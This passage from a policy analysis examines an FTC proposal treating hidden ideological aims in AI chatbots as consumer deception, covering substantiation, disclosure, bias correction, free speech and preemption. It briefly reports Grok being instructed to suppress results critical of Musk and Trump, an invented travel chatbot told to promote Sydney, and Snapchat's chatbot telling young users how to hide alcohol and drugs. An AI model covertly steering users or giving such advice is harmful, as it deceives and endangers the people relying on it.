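An implied claim this broad could also cover more than ideology. Moriarty suggests that users might reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's, to keep their data reasonably secure, and to rely only on lawfully acquired training data. By the same reasoning, a company that failed to meet any one of these expectations would have to disclose that prominently. A proposal meant to reduce regulatory burden could therefore give a future FTC a great deal of power over AI companies.

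He also finds the theory hard to reconcile with the record of Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. Ferguson earlier opposed referring a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department. That complaint isn't public, but three states have accused Snapchat's parent company of advertising the chatbot as safe when it told young users how to hide alcohol and drugs from their parents. If the FTC's complaint was similar, it involved a much more explicit promise than those in the proposal.

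Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, accepts more of the theory than most of the critics do. He agrees that the FTC Act covers AI products, that a company's motive is irrelevant, that fine print can't correct a prominent false impression, and that hidden aims can deceive people. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue. The state attorneys general agree that users rely on AI companies' public statements and that the law can hold the companies to them.

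Sayyed mainly objects to the lack of evidence. Unless an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers infer it. He considers slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" to be *puffery*, exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. The 90% figure may show that people rely on chatbots, but it isn't evidence of what they think the company trained its chatbot to do. People could rely on a chatbot just as much while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

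Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also point out that AI companies make different promises. Anthropic has advertised Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which suggests some caution, while the word "unfiltered" suggests the opposite. The International Center for Law & Economics examined the claims the major AI providers make and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcing its theory.

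A survey could settle part of this. Suppose researchers show 500 people Grok's slogan and another 500 only the chatbot's name and price, then ask both groups whether the company would give its chatbot political aims without telling users. If 62% of the first group and 55% of the second say it wouldn't, the slogan accounts for about seven percentage points. To hold the company responsible for the expectation that the 55% had without seeing the slogan, the FTC would have to argue that merely offering a chatbot implies a promise, as its staff once argued about tractors.

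Surveys could also test whether the FTC has chosen its exemptions fairly. The proposal's examples of hidden ideology all come from the political left, and it exempts some refusals without analysing whether they deceive anyone. Sayyed argues that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from their objective in the same formal sense as an undisclosed aim of promoting equity. The same disclosure rule should therefore apply to both, unless consumers expect one and not the other. The FTC offered no evidence that they do, although most people would probably expect a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb but not to change historical facts.

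The FTC's theory would work best when a company has made a specific promise and its instruction to the model is known. Grok's February 2025 instruction to block results critical of Musk and Trump is a possible example. If xAI was already promising "unfiltered answers" at the time, the FTC could have compared the promise with the instruction without deciding whether either man spreads misinformation. xAI could still have argued that such a short-lived change wasn't material because it didn't affect anyone's decision to use Grok.

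### Substantiation and disclosure

Many of these difficulties disappear when a company makes an explicit claim. The FTC already requires companies to have evidence for their product claims, a rule known as *substantiation*. The agency has brought cases over DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, Workado's claims about the accuracy of its AI-text detector, and Evolv's claims about its weapons scanners. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the FTC's earlier AI initiatives mostly concerned capability claims like these.

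ZwillGen thinks this rule is enough for AI. The FTC would ask what the company claimed, whether it tested the claim, and whether it looked for possible harms, including biased results.

Suppose the travel company advertises that its chatbot correctly answers 80% of factual questions about Australia. In the invented test of 200 questions, the chatbot got 70% right when instructed to promote Sydney (95% confidence interval about 64% to 76%), which is good evidence against the advertised figure. Without the instruction, it got 78% right (about 72% to 84%), which is consistent with that figure.

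The FTC could rely on the 70% figure alone, without comparing the chatbot to a second version. But the advertisement would be just as false if the company had used a weak model and added no instruction, and the cause probably wouldn't matter to a customer who booked a hotel in the wrong city. Substantiation therefore protects customers from poor answers whatever the cause, while the FTC's proposal targets only one.

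Companies can also promise less to avoid having to substantiate their claims. The law firm Steptoe (2026) advises them to consider whether their public statements about accuracy match the objectives their models optimise. Some companies could respond by testing more carefully, and others by replacing figures with slogans too vague to test.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF would prefer factual disclosures. One option is a *model card*, a standard summary of technical facts about a model, similar to a nutrition label. Another is to publish the system prompt, which 89% of participants in a 2026 study supported at least to some degree. The prompt already exists, so publishing it wouldn't force a company to describe its values. The three groups think benchmark results aren't yet reliable enough for a legal requirement, though companies could use them to support claims they already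 make.

Publishing the system prompt would expose the travel company's instruction. But it wouldn't reveal a preference for Sydney that came from training, and customers couldn't tell whether the published prompt was complete. Grok's apparently wasn't in July 2025. A disclosure rule would therefore need an auditor with access to the running system.

### Does correcting bias make a system less accurate?

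The FTC's main concern about Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination is that it could push developers to distort accurate outputs to make results more even across groups. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. ZwillGen goes further and argues that reducing bias makes a system more accurate. Reducing bias can make a system more or less accurate, depending on what the system measures and what its users need to know.

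Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of borrowers, one with a 10% default rate and the other with a 20% default rate, and its model predicts both rates correctly. To even out the results, the developer changes the model to predict 15% for everyone. The average prediction is still right, but the model now overestimates the first group's risk by half and underestimates the second group's by a quarter. The Brier score, for which lower is better, rises from 0.125 to 0.1275. Measured against actual defaults, the change is a distortion, as the FTC fears.

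Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing visits to its sickest patients, and uses a score that predicts each patient's medical costs. Two groups are equally ill, but one has more trouble getting appointments and so receives less care. Its patients cost $7,000 a year on average, while the others cost $10,000. The score predicts both figures correctly. If the hospital offers visits to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will leave out patients who are just as ill as the ones it includes.

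| Score for patients with poor access | Error as a forecast of cost | Error as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Original: $7,000 | None | $3,000 too low |
| Corrected: $10,000 | $3,000 too high | None |

The correction makes the score worse at predicting costs and better at finding the sickest patients. What the vendor promised determines whether it deceived the hospital. If it sold the score as a forecast of spending, a secret correction would break that promise. If it sold the score as a way to find patients who need help, the uncorrected version would be the misleading one. (Both examples are invented.)

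The choice of test photographs can hide bias in a facial recognition system. Developers trained early systems mostly on white men's faces, and ZwillGen notes that the systems worked well for white men and worse for women and people with darker skin. If a system identifies 99% of white men correctly and 80% of everyone else, it scores 97.1% on a test where white men make up 90% of the photographs, but 85.7% where they make up 30%. Training on a wider range of faces can improve the results for everyone else without making them worse for white men, so fairness and accuracy need not conflict.

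Colorado's original law could have encouraged any of these changes. A lender worried about liability for uneven results might have made its predictions equal, and a hospital might have corrected a score that overlooked some of its sickest patients. So the FTC's fear was reasonable for some systems, but that doesn't mean compliance would generally have required false outputs. According to Reed Smith (2026), the FTC emphasises that Colorado's act makes AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes that their customers cause. A developer who can't control how customers use a model has a stronger incentive to even out its results in advance.

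Colorado's revised law should weaken this argument, because it relies on civil rights laws that companies already had to obey. In a footnote that PPC Land quotes, the FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" the law but maintains that it "poses many of the same concerns". If the concern is that anti-discrimination rules pressure companies to alter a model's outputs, it applies equally to federal civil rights law, which the FTC cannot override.

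The FTC's theory also fits these systems awkwardly. Most borrowers never see the lender's risk score, let alone the advertisement for it. The lender is the customer most likely to be misled by a secret adjustment, and the developer could prevent that by explaining the adjustment in the product's documentation.

### Free speech

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The groups think the same reasoning covers a developer's choices about training and instructions. They ask readers to imagine the FTC announcing that, because newspapers claim to report the truth, any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer.

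The comparison is persuasive when a promise is inferred from the nature of the product, but less so when a company has made a specific false claim. A newspaper that advertised its restaurant reviews as unpaid while charging restaurants for them would have a weak free speech defence, because governments can punish fraud. Sayyed also notes that *Moody* didn't decide how the First Amendment applies to AI training, and that some justices have called this an open question.

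The required disclosure raises a separate problem. The Supreme Court allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising. A notice that hotels pay for promotion would probably qualify, but one saying that the company puts ideology ahead of accuracy probably wouldn't, because companies and regulators would disagree about whether it was true. Sayyed thinks the FTC could avoid this problem by asking only for a factual description of what a system aims to do.

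The three groups also warn that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science, vaccine safety or American history. That risk is much smaller under Moriarty's reading, because the FTC would have to prove that the company had misdescribed its product. The risk is greater if officials can infer a promise of accuracy from a chatbot's existence and then decide which answers are inaccurate.

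### Can the FTC override state laws?

The FTC accepts that the FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law, so it relies on an implied conflict. Courts recognise such a conflict when a company can't obey both laws at once, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

The proposal's disclosure rule makes it very hard to show that a company can't obey both laws. If Colorado's law led a developer to predict a 15% default rate for everyone, the developer could make the change and tell lenders about it, complying with Colorado's law without deceiving its customers. Sayyed and Moriarty both make this argument, and I can't see a good answer to it unless a state also prohibits the disclosure.

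The remaining claim is that the state law is an obstacle to federal law. Moriarty notes that the Supreme Court has narrowed this doctrine, and that Ferguson himself called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The proposal claims only that federal law preempts state law "to the extent it conflicts", and it doesn't identify a state law that requires deception.

The Cato Institute worries about a patchwork of state AI rules but questions whether Section 5 is an appropriate tool for dealing with it. The state attorneys general argue that only Congress and the courts can determine that federal law preempts a state's. Sayyed writes that the FTC could create binding rules for the whole industry only through a formal procedure with advance notice, hearings and judicial review. He would replace the preemption argument with the narrower point that complying with a state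 law doesn't excuse a company that deceives its customers.

However, the Constitution limits which outputs states can compel. A law that required chatbots to give the state's preferred answers to political questions could violate the First Amendment even if every company disclosed that it was complying. The lawsuit that xAI and the Justice Department brought against Colorado's original act also relies on the Constitution, so a court could decide it without finding that any output was truthful before the state intervened.
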